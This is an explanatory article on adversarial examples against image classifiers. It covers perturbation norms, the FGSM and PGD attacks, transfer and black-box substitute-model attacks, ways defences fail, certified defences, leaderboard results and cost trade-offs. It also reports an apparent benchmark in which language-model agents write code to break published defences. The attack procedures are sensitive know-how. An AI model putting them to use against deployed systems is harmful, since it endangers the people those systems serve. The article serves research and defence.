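# Adversarial examples research and its thin uptake in deployed vision systems

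## What adversarial examples are and how much has been written about them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Most of the early research concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". In the typical experiment, a researcher alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier's label changes. Since 2014 researchers have written thousands of papers on constructing these inputs and defending against them. Firms that run vision systems have adopted few of the defences, and critics, some from inside the field, argue that much of the work assumed an attacker unlike any real one.

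### The broad definition and the narrow one

The definition above is deliberately broad. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt it because it emphasizes the adversary. An input counts because an attacker supplied it, whatever it looks like. Examples include a spam email reworded to get past a filter and malware rewritten to look harmless to a detector. The definition does not require a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designed inputs may also fool a hand-written classification rule, and that camouflage fools people.

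Evasion in this wide sense is older than deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to the mid-2000s, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that slight edits to a spam message could get it past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek then developed "good word" attacks, in which the spammer pads a message with words the filter associates with legitimate mail. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Tekeste and colleagues consider it a widespread misconception that the subject began in 2014. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, likewise start their history with attacks on simpler algorithms.

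Work on adversarial examples for deep vision models began around 2014. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which first circulated in December 2013, though later authors usually date it to 2014. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly, and altered each one until the label became "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They managed to cause a misclassification for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

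Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, yet the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

This work led to the narrow definition that soon dominated, in which an adversarial example is a small perturbation of an image that the model otherwise classifies correctly. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues cited about seventy papers that treated resistance to restricted perturbations as a gain in security, a premise they disputed. The restriction was still useful in experiments, which need some assurance that the true label has stayed the same. A tight limit on the size of the change provides that assurance without anyone having to inspect each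 picture. Without such a limit, the label can change, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. Someone who paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign may simply have made a yield sign, in which case the classifier should label it as one.

### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. At each pixel a colour image has one value for red, one for green and one for blue, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. Researchers measure its size with an lp norm, and three versions appear throughout the literature:

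- The l0 norm counts the values that change at all. It ignores how far each one moves. (Some papers count pixels instead of single values.)
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.

*Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing classifiers, computes the l0 and l-infinity distances this way, after dividing every value by the width of the permitted range so that the result doesn't depend on the image file's scale. A norm-bounded attack may use any perturbation whose norm stays below a fixed limit, epsilon (ε).

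In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, each image measures 32 by 32 pixels and so has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Experimenters commonly set the l-infinity limit at 8/255, which lets each value change by up to eight steps out of 255. An attacker who changes every value by the full amount moves the image an l2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white is a quite different perturbation, but it covers almost the same l2 distance, √3 or about 1.73, because each of the pixel's three values changes by 1.

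| Perturbation of a 32 × 32 colour image | l0 (values changed) | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The l2 norm gives similar values to a faint texture over the whole picture and a single white dot, while the l0 and l-infinity norms give them very different values. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same l-infinity limit of 8/255 permits an l2 distance of about 12.2, so an epsilon is hard to interpret without the norm and the image resolution. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents attacks for all three norms and states that none of them perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

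### From a gradient to an attack

Training a classifier relies on a loss function, L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights, x is the image and y is its correct label. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The result is the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 slopes.

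Szegedy and colleagues used such gradients to look for the smallest change r, measured by its l2 norm, that would make the classifier give an image x a chosen wrong label l. Every pixel value had to stay in the valid range. Because solving this exactly is hard, they used a general-purpose optimisation routine called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), and searched for a weight c that produced the wrong label. The method worked but was slow, since every image needed its own search.

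A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the work to a single step. They fixed the l-infinity limit in advance and asked which perturbation within it would raise the loss the most. Suppose that the loss behaves like a straight line near the image. Each value then contributes its slope times its change, and the attacker does best by moving every value the full distance ε, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. The adversarial image is

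x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient per image, which takes about as much compute as one training step on that image.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a purely linear model to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sign attack shifts the total by ε·m·n, which is about 96m for 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255. If the signs are chosen at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, the typical shift is then ε·m·√n, or about 1.7m, which is about 55 times smaller even though the perturbation has the same l-infinity size. On this account, networks are vulnerable because they have many inputs and behave almost linearly, as a result of being designed to be easy to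 train. This also explains why heavy random noise had so little effect in the MNIST experiment.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported that, with ε at 0.25, the one-step attack made a simple linear classifier get 99.9% of altered MNIST digits wrong and a stronger neural network get 89.4% wrong. The stronger network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change anyone can see. They defended the choice by arguing that MNIST digits are close to pure black and white and remain easy to read. For an ordinary photograph, they used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

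Real networks are only roughly linear, so the direction that looks best from the original image may stop being the best one a short way along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
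2. Compute the gradient at that point and move every value a small distance α in the direction of its sign.
3. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 (out of 255) and α to 2, and took seven steps during training. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

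Attacks that take more steps can lower accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under the same perturbation limit, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and any measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack on the same images may lower it.

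How much lower is a matter of judgement. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be rare points with far higher loss that such attacks don't find.

### What the attacker knows and controls

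A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack), such as having a stop sign read as a yield sign. The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacks in the previous section are all white-box, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot consider this limited access the realistic assumption in most cases.

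Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on their own model and uses it against the target. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with two small neural networks for MNIST. Images made to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and images made for the smaller fooled the larger 6.6% of the time, whereas stronger random noise fooled neither. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot later reported transfer rates from under 1% to 100%, depending on the types of model the attacker used and targeted.

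An attacker who has no suitable model can build one. In the procedure that Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe, the attacker submits a few real images, say of each traffic sign, to the target system and trains a substitute model on the images and the labels the system returns. The attacker then generates new images chosen to reveal where the target's labels change, submits those too, and retrains. Once the substitute's labels match the target's often enough, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target. Other black-box methods skip the substitute and improve an image by trial and error, but they need many more queries, which a watchful operator may notice.

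Attacks can be much weaker when the attacker lacks access to the network. The resistant CIFAR-10 network described above had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Seven-step PGD reduced this to 50.0% with full access, to 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and to only 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training.

All of these attackers give a digital file directly to the model. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object or scene that a camera records. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot outline the steps for a self-driving car: a road sign, a camera, preprocessing, the classifier and the brakes. A physical attacker controls only the sign. Kurakin and colleagues had already shown that altered images could still mislead a classifier after passing through a camera. But a limit of 8/255 per pixel value has no natural meaning for a roadside sign,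 because a cloud or a few metres of distance may change the recorded values by more.

### Counting the papers

The usual measure of the field's output is a list kept by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was at Google in the list's early years. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019) reported a total of over 1,000 papers in August 2019, growing by more than one a day. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, an average of between five and six new papers a day since August 2019. A research group at Waseda has continued the list and by 1 September 2026 had counted 2,806 more papers, about eight a day, bringing the total to 16,503.

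The total is less reliable than it looks. Carlini (2018) called his list unfiltered, and its continuation relies on an automatic classifier. The classifier compares the words in each new submission to arXiv, the preprint server, with those of the original 13,697 entries and keeps anything it scores at 40% or more. In testing, it ranked a paper from the list above a paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. That is a strong result on the older papers, but the test did not measure how many papers just over the threshold belong on the list. If the scores can be read as probabilities, a paper scored at 40% is more likely than not to be off-topic. The August 2026 entries include a paper on the telemetry of Spectre, a processor vulnerability (46%), and one on defence resources in a mathematical contest known as a General Lotto game (40%).

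The classifier also gave a high score, 94%, to a paper on poisoning the training of a distributed model, although poisoning corrupts what a model learns and involves no adversarial example in either sense of the term. The classifier learned from Carlini's list, so that list probably included similar papers. Both counts also miss work that never appeared on arXiv, and neither measures the papers' quality or how much they repeat one another.

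For vision systems, the larger difficulty is that the field's subject has changed. Tekeste and colleagues describe a field that worked mainly on images after 2014 and has lately moved towards language models, where attacks use wording instead of pixel changes. A rough sort of the 226 entries for August 2026, based on titles alone, supports this.

| Subject suggested by the title | Papers | Share |
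|---|---|---|
| Language models, software agents, text | about 89 | 39% |
| Vision | about 37 | 16% |
| Vision-language models, image generation | about 25 | 11% |
| No domain named | about 35 | 15% |
| Other (network intrusion, speech, distributed training and so on) | about 40 | 18% |

Counted strictly, one recent paper in six concerns vision. Including models that combine images with text raises the share to a little over a quarter. The share would be about 43% if every paper that names no domain ran its experiments on images. Some may have, since general methods often use CIFAR-10 and similar image benchmarks. If August was typical of the year, the 2,806 papers in the continuation would include about 460 on vision alone, or 770 with the mixed models. The share was probably much higher among the 13,697 older entries, because the field started with vision.

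Vision research is still active despite its smaller share. Thirty-seven papers in a month is more than one a day, roughly the pace Carlini reported for the whole field in 2019. Several of the August titles also fall outside the narrow definition, including one on camouflage clothing meant to defeat person detectors and another on hiding people from thermal cameras.

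## What the defences achieve and what they cost

Much of this literature proposes ways to protect a classifier. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of arXiv papers and found 1,652 that appeared to concern defences. They write that most defences take one of three approaches: training the model on adversarial examples, adding a second classifier that detects and rejects them, or cleaning each image before the model sees it. A smaller group, called certified defences, comes with a mathematical proof of robustness. Many of the published claims about defences were wrong, and the defences that held up made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

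### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average loss low after an attacker has done their worst to every image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the version due to Mądry and colleagues as a min-max problem:

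min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δ|∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the norm-bounded attacker's problem from the previous section. The outer minimum is the trainer's search for weights that limit the harm from even the worst perturbation. E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over training images x and their labels y.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD, the multi-step attack described earlier. With Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, one training step goes like this:

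1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each image, with ε at 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, as in ordinary training.

Each step of adversarial training needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, instead of the usual one, so training for the same number of steps takes roughly eight times as much computation. The attack has to be run again for every batch because the weights have changed and old adversarial examples may no longer work.

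The protection depends on the attack used in step 2. If that attack is weak, the network learns to resist a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues also note that training only on l-infinity perturbations gives limited robustness under other norms.

### Why most other defences failed

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and for several years researchers proposed alternatives that needed less and seemed to work better. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed resistance to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients: the networks were still vulnerable, but attackers could no longer find adversarial examples by following the gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within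 the limits set in the original papers. The remaining two defences held up, and both were forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient *shattered* when the defence includes a step with no useful slope, which is one of several ways a gradient can mislead an attacker. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the calculated slope is zero. To attack such defences, they ran the real defence when computing the network's answer but substituted a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration of the attack but good enough over many iterations.

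Gradients are *stochastic* when the defence alters the image or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws. In other defences, a long chain of computations makes the gradient *vanish or explode*. One example is PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the image before classification. Here too, attackers got round the problem with a smooth approximation.

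| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Plain adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, which is better than the thermometer result. Adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack. The network had been trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

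The original evaluation contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can do everything that an attacker without it can, so the white-box attack must have been failing. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a failing attack: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

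These failures continued after 2018. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard discussed below, five of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models keep less than 8% accuracy under attack, and one keeps none. The true number of failures is probably higher. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so many defences may never have faced an independent attack. The lack of a published break is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

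Automated attacks could fill this gap. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model agent that can write and run code can break published defences unaided. An attack succeeds if it brings the defended model's accuracy below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues assembled 51 implementations of defences from real research code, and added 24 that two researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. The best agent on the real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 (21%). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%), but fewer than 11 of the 51 real implementations.

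Most of the Claude 3.7 agent's failures came before it had obtained gradients. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and built a working multi-step attack on half of those 22. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in the benchmark isn't a definitive break, since they may have run some defences with poor settings. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Language models have improved considerably since early 2025, so 21% is better read as a lower bound on what an agent could break now.

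The benchmark also shows how hard it would have been for a firm just to try these defences. Carlini and colleagues picked out 211 papers with distinct defences and public code, and got the code from 46 of them running. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's answer, so new attacks cannot invalidate the guarantee. The most widely applicable method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's pixels, classifies all the copies, and returns the most frequent label.

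Suppose that the classifier gives label A with probability at least pA under this noise, and every other label with probability at most pB. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified radius, measured in the l2 norm, as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

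The formula comes from a worst case. Adding a perturbation to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. This lowers the probability of A the most when the images labelled A all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. After a shift of length r, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both reach 50% at a shift of 0.64, so A stays ahead under any smaller shift.

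An l2 radius of 0.64 covers only small changes. Turning a single black pixel white in a 32 × 32 colour image is a distance of 1.73, well outside the radius. A perturbation that changes every value in that image equally stays inside the radius only up to about 2.9 steps out of 255, whereas CIFAR-10 experiments usually allow eight. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the limit is 0.4 of a step, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

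The radius grows only slowly with more computation. The defender has to estimate pA from a finite number of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. If all of 100 copies receive label A, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. If all the copies agree, the radius is 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.60 with 10,000, which is still less than the distance needed to turn one black pixel white. A larger σ would increase the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers pA. The model has to process all the copies each time it classifies an image, although it can do so in parallel.

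Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, and that the word "guarantee" encourages users to think it does. A certificate establishes that the classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with probability 0.75. This classifier would receive a certificate for every image even though it is useless.

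For the same reason, an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. The radius then measures the distance from the wrong label to some other label, possibly the right one. The certificate also applies to only one norm. Rotating or shifting a picture can produce a large l2 distance without making it look odd, so the certificate usually doesn't cover such attacks. Cullen and colleagues note that an attacker who can see the radius learns where not to look for adversarial examples, and they advise showing it only to trusted users.

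Part of this criticism is about how people use certificates. On test images with known labels, a researcher can measure the share that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. That share is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who starts from similar images and stays within the radius. But a firm can't conclude from the certificate for one incoming image that nobody has tampered with it. Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is still protection, but think users will probably relax their other precautions.

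A second family of certified defences, interval bound propagation, calculates the highest and lowest value that every unit in the network could take under any permitted perturbation. It avoids the noisy copies, but requires special training and a lot of memory, which restricts it to smaller networks. One such model on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10, and the strongest attack so far reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof understates its robustness by at most 0.4 percentage points. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 44.73%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary undefended network.

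### The benchmark standings

The failures of 2018 led researchers to standardise their tests. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than originally published for almost every defence in a large study. The leaderboard also records the result of a tailored attack if it lowers a model's accuracy further.

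The leading CIFAR-10 entry is from Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly better result that isn't among the current entries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's figures for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet limit is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10.

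| Model | Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defended WideResNet-28-10, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| RobustBench leader, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| RobustBench leader, 2024 | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% |

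(WideResNet is a family of convolutional image classifiers. The numbers after the name give the depth and width of the network.)

Defences have made real progress, but it has slowed. The best CIFAR-10 figure rose by about 22 points between 2018 and October 2020, then by another nine by 2025. Bunzel found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024.

The ImageNet figure may be a little high. The leading RobustBench model uses MeanSparse, a step added after adversarial training. Two CIFAR-10 models that use the same step lost 2.2 and 3.1 points when researchers attacked them with the smooth-approximation trick described above. However, the standings may understate what the largest training runs can achieve. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet l-infinity record by 11.4 points with a much larger network and a web-scale training set, but the RobustBench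 leader is a different model.

Even the best of these models would offer weak protection against an attacker who can choose among several images. At 73.71% robust accuracy, the model misclassifies about one image in four under attack. If the failures were independent, an attacker with five images to choose from would have a 78% chance that at least one works.

### The cost in accuracy and compute

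Papers on robust models generally report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an undefended model. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 defended models on RobustBench. The best undefended model available in 2024 had 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The RobustBench leaders score 5.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points lower on ImageNet, which means they misclassify about thirteen times as many ordinary images on CIFAR-10 and more than twice as many on ImageNet.

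Robustness accounts for only part of that gap, because the best undefended models often have a better design or were trained on far more data. Bunzel therefore also compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons, all on CIFAR, use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The averages also include many old models, and recent ones lose less. The best defended WideResNet-28-10 is 2.6 points below RobustBench's undefended network of that design, or 3.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses as the reference.

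Researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap can be removed. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent, and later work by Pang and colleagues arguing that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two. Bunzel's own figures show the gap shrinking but still present on every benchmark.

Researchers narrowed the gap largely by using more data and more compute. Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million images from an image generator called a diffusion model. In one experiment, a smaller version of their network trained only on the real images reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% against a 40-step PGD attack. When generated images made up 90% of the training mix, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images. To use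 this method, a firm that works with specialised images, such as X-rays or photos of factory parts, would first need a generator that makes good ones.

Wu and colleagues trained their best model for 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's machine-learning processors, at 3.18 batches of 1,024 images a second. An epoch here must mean roughly 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, because 10,000 passes through all 50 million images would have taken almost five years. On that reading, the run took about 43 hours. The smaller version, trained for 2,000 epochs on the same hardware, took about 2.6 hours and reached 71.31% robust accuracy. The best model scored 3.7 points higher but took about sixteen times as long to train. Neither time includes generating the images, and training on images larger than CIFAR-10's tiny ones would take longer.

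Researchers training robust models on ImageNet save compute by using only a few attack steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes large robust models trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD. Each training step needs four gradient computations, three for the attack and one to update the weights, so a run takes about four times as much compute as an ordinary run of the same length.

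### When a defence pays

A defence makes a firm's vision system less accurate on ordinary images and helps only on attacked ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are.

Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Let c₀ and c₁ be the error rates on clean images without and with the defence, and a₀ and a₁ the corresponding error rates on attacked images. The overall error rate is (1 − p)·c₀ + p·a₀ without the defence and (1 − p)·c₁ + p·a₁ with it. The defence lowers the total when the errors it avoids outnumber the errors it adds:

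p · (a₀ − a₁) > (1 − p) · (c₁ − c₀).

Solving for p gives

p > (c₁ − c₀) / [(c₁ − c₀) + (a₀ − a₁)].

The attacked share must exceed the added clean error divided by the sum of the added clean error and the avoided attack error.

Suppose a defence raises the error rate on clean images from 5% to 10% and lowers it on attacked images from 100% to 40%. The defence reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than 5 / (5 + 60), or about 7.7%, of the images. If they alter 1% of 10,000 images, the undefended model makes 595 errors and the defended one makes 1,030. If they alter 20%, the undefended model makes 2,400 errors and the defended one makes 1,600.

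The same calculation works for the benchmark models, if undefended models get every attacked image wrong.

| Defended model | Undefended comparison | Added clean error (points) | Avoided attack error (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, 94.78% | 7.64 | 44.04 | 14.8% |
| Best WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Same design, 94.78% | 2.62 | 67.73 | 3.7% |
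| RobustBench leader, CIFAR-10 | Best of 2024, 99.50% | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% |
| RobustBench leader, ImageNet | Typical matched design, 83.12% | 4.32 | 62.12 | 6.5% |
| RobustBench leader, ImageNet | Best of 2024, 91.00% | 12.20 | 62.12 | 16.4% |

Six years of research cut the share of CIFAR-10 inputs that attackers must alter before the defence is justified from 14.8% to 3.7%, for networks of similar design. But for a firm that would otherwise use the best undefended model, the defence is still justified only if attackers alter at least one input in fourteen, or one in six on ImageNet.

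The most important thing the calculation leaves out is that some errors do more harm than others. If a successful attack does k times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, each attack error avoided counts k times, and the break-even share becomes (c₁ − c₀) / [(c₁ − c₀) + k·(a₀ − a₁)]. With k at 100, the illustrative threshold drops from 7.7% to 0.08%, or about one input in 1,200. A defence could therefore be worth using in a system that checks faces at a border but not in a photo-sorting service, even if both use the same model. In a medical or driving system, an ordinary mistake may do as much harm as an attack, so the threshold may not fall at all.

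The formula also leaves out the money and time needed to train for longer, generate data, employ engineers to maintain the defence, and repeat the whole process whenever the firm updates its model. Certified defences based on smoothing require extra computation for every image classified.

The error rates under attack are also open to question. The benchmarks assume an attacker who has full access to the model and stays within the norm limit. Whether real attackers resemble this is disputed. Attackers without full access fail more often even against the undefended model, so the defence has fewer errors to prevent. Suppose only 30% of attacks succeed without the defence and 12% with it. The defence then avoids 18 points of error instead of 60, and the break-even share in the illustrative case rises to about 22%.

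Finally, p can depend on the defence itself. A defence may discourage some attackers, and the firm can't count the attacks this prevents as part of the benefit. Other attackers may switch to changes outside the norm limit, where a₁ could be close to a₀ while the defence still lowers accuracy on clean images.

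## The argument that norm-bounded attacks match no real attacker

Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses depends partly on whether attackers stay within the norm limit it covers. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers had no good reason to expect attackers to do so. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain and one at Princeton. The criticism came from inside the field, since one of the five was Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had introduced the usual measure of robustness.

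They aimed it at papers that present resistance to small, restricted perturbations as a gain in security. They exempted some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, and also work that studies perturbations for other purposes, such as better generalisation or imitating biological vision. In outline, the argument has five premises:

1. Papers on defences against small perturbations claim to make systems more secure.
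2. A claim about security needs a realistic threat model, with an attacker whose goals and abilities resemble those found around some real system.
3. No known real case requires a perturbation that people can't distinguish from the original.
4. Even if one did, lp distance is a poor measure of what people notice.
5. Robustness within an lp limit doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

If all five claims hold, a better score on the standard benchmarks is not evidence that a system is harder to attack in practice. The argument depends heavily on the claim that defences against norm-bounded attacks do not carry over to realistic ones. If they did, the unrealistic attacker would be a harmless simplification.

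### Security claims and threat models

The papers clearly claimed security benefits. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Yet the defence papers they surveyed mentioned real-world examples only occasionally and almost never discussed them at length. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work under the usual rules that tried to secure a real system. *Adversarial Examples*, a literature review from October 2018, similarly found that very few publications gave a concrete threat model and almost none discussed why an attacker would prefer adversarial examples to some other attack.

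One reply is that security was never the only reason to study adversarial examples. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes research on real adversaries from research on a system's worst-case behaviour. An engineer may want to know how a self-driving car handles the worst possible input even if nobody is trying to make it crash. Adversarial examples also give a lower bound on a network's error when formal verification is infeasible. Gilmer and colleagues accept this reply, and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of to security. The reply therefore defends only papers that make no security claim.

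A threat model can also be useful without being realistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that even a defence with no security purpose needs a threat model, because without one no experiment could contradict the claims made for it. A norm limit makes such claims testable. "No perturbation below 8/255 changes the answer" is precise enough to disprove even if no real attacker would respect the limit, and this precision allowed other researchers to show that many published defences failed.

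### Five attacker action spaces

To describe more plausible attackers, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by their *action space*, the set of inputs an attacker is free to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that a person can't tell | A photograph with invisible pixel changes (no real case found) |
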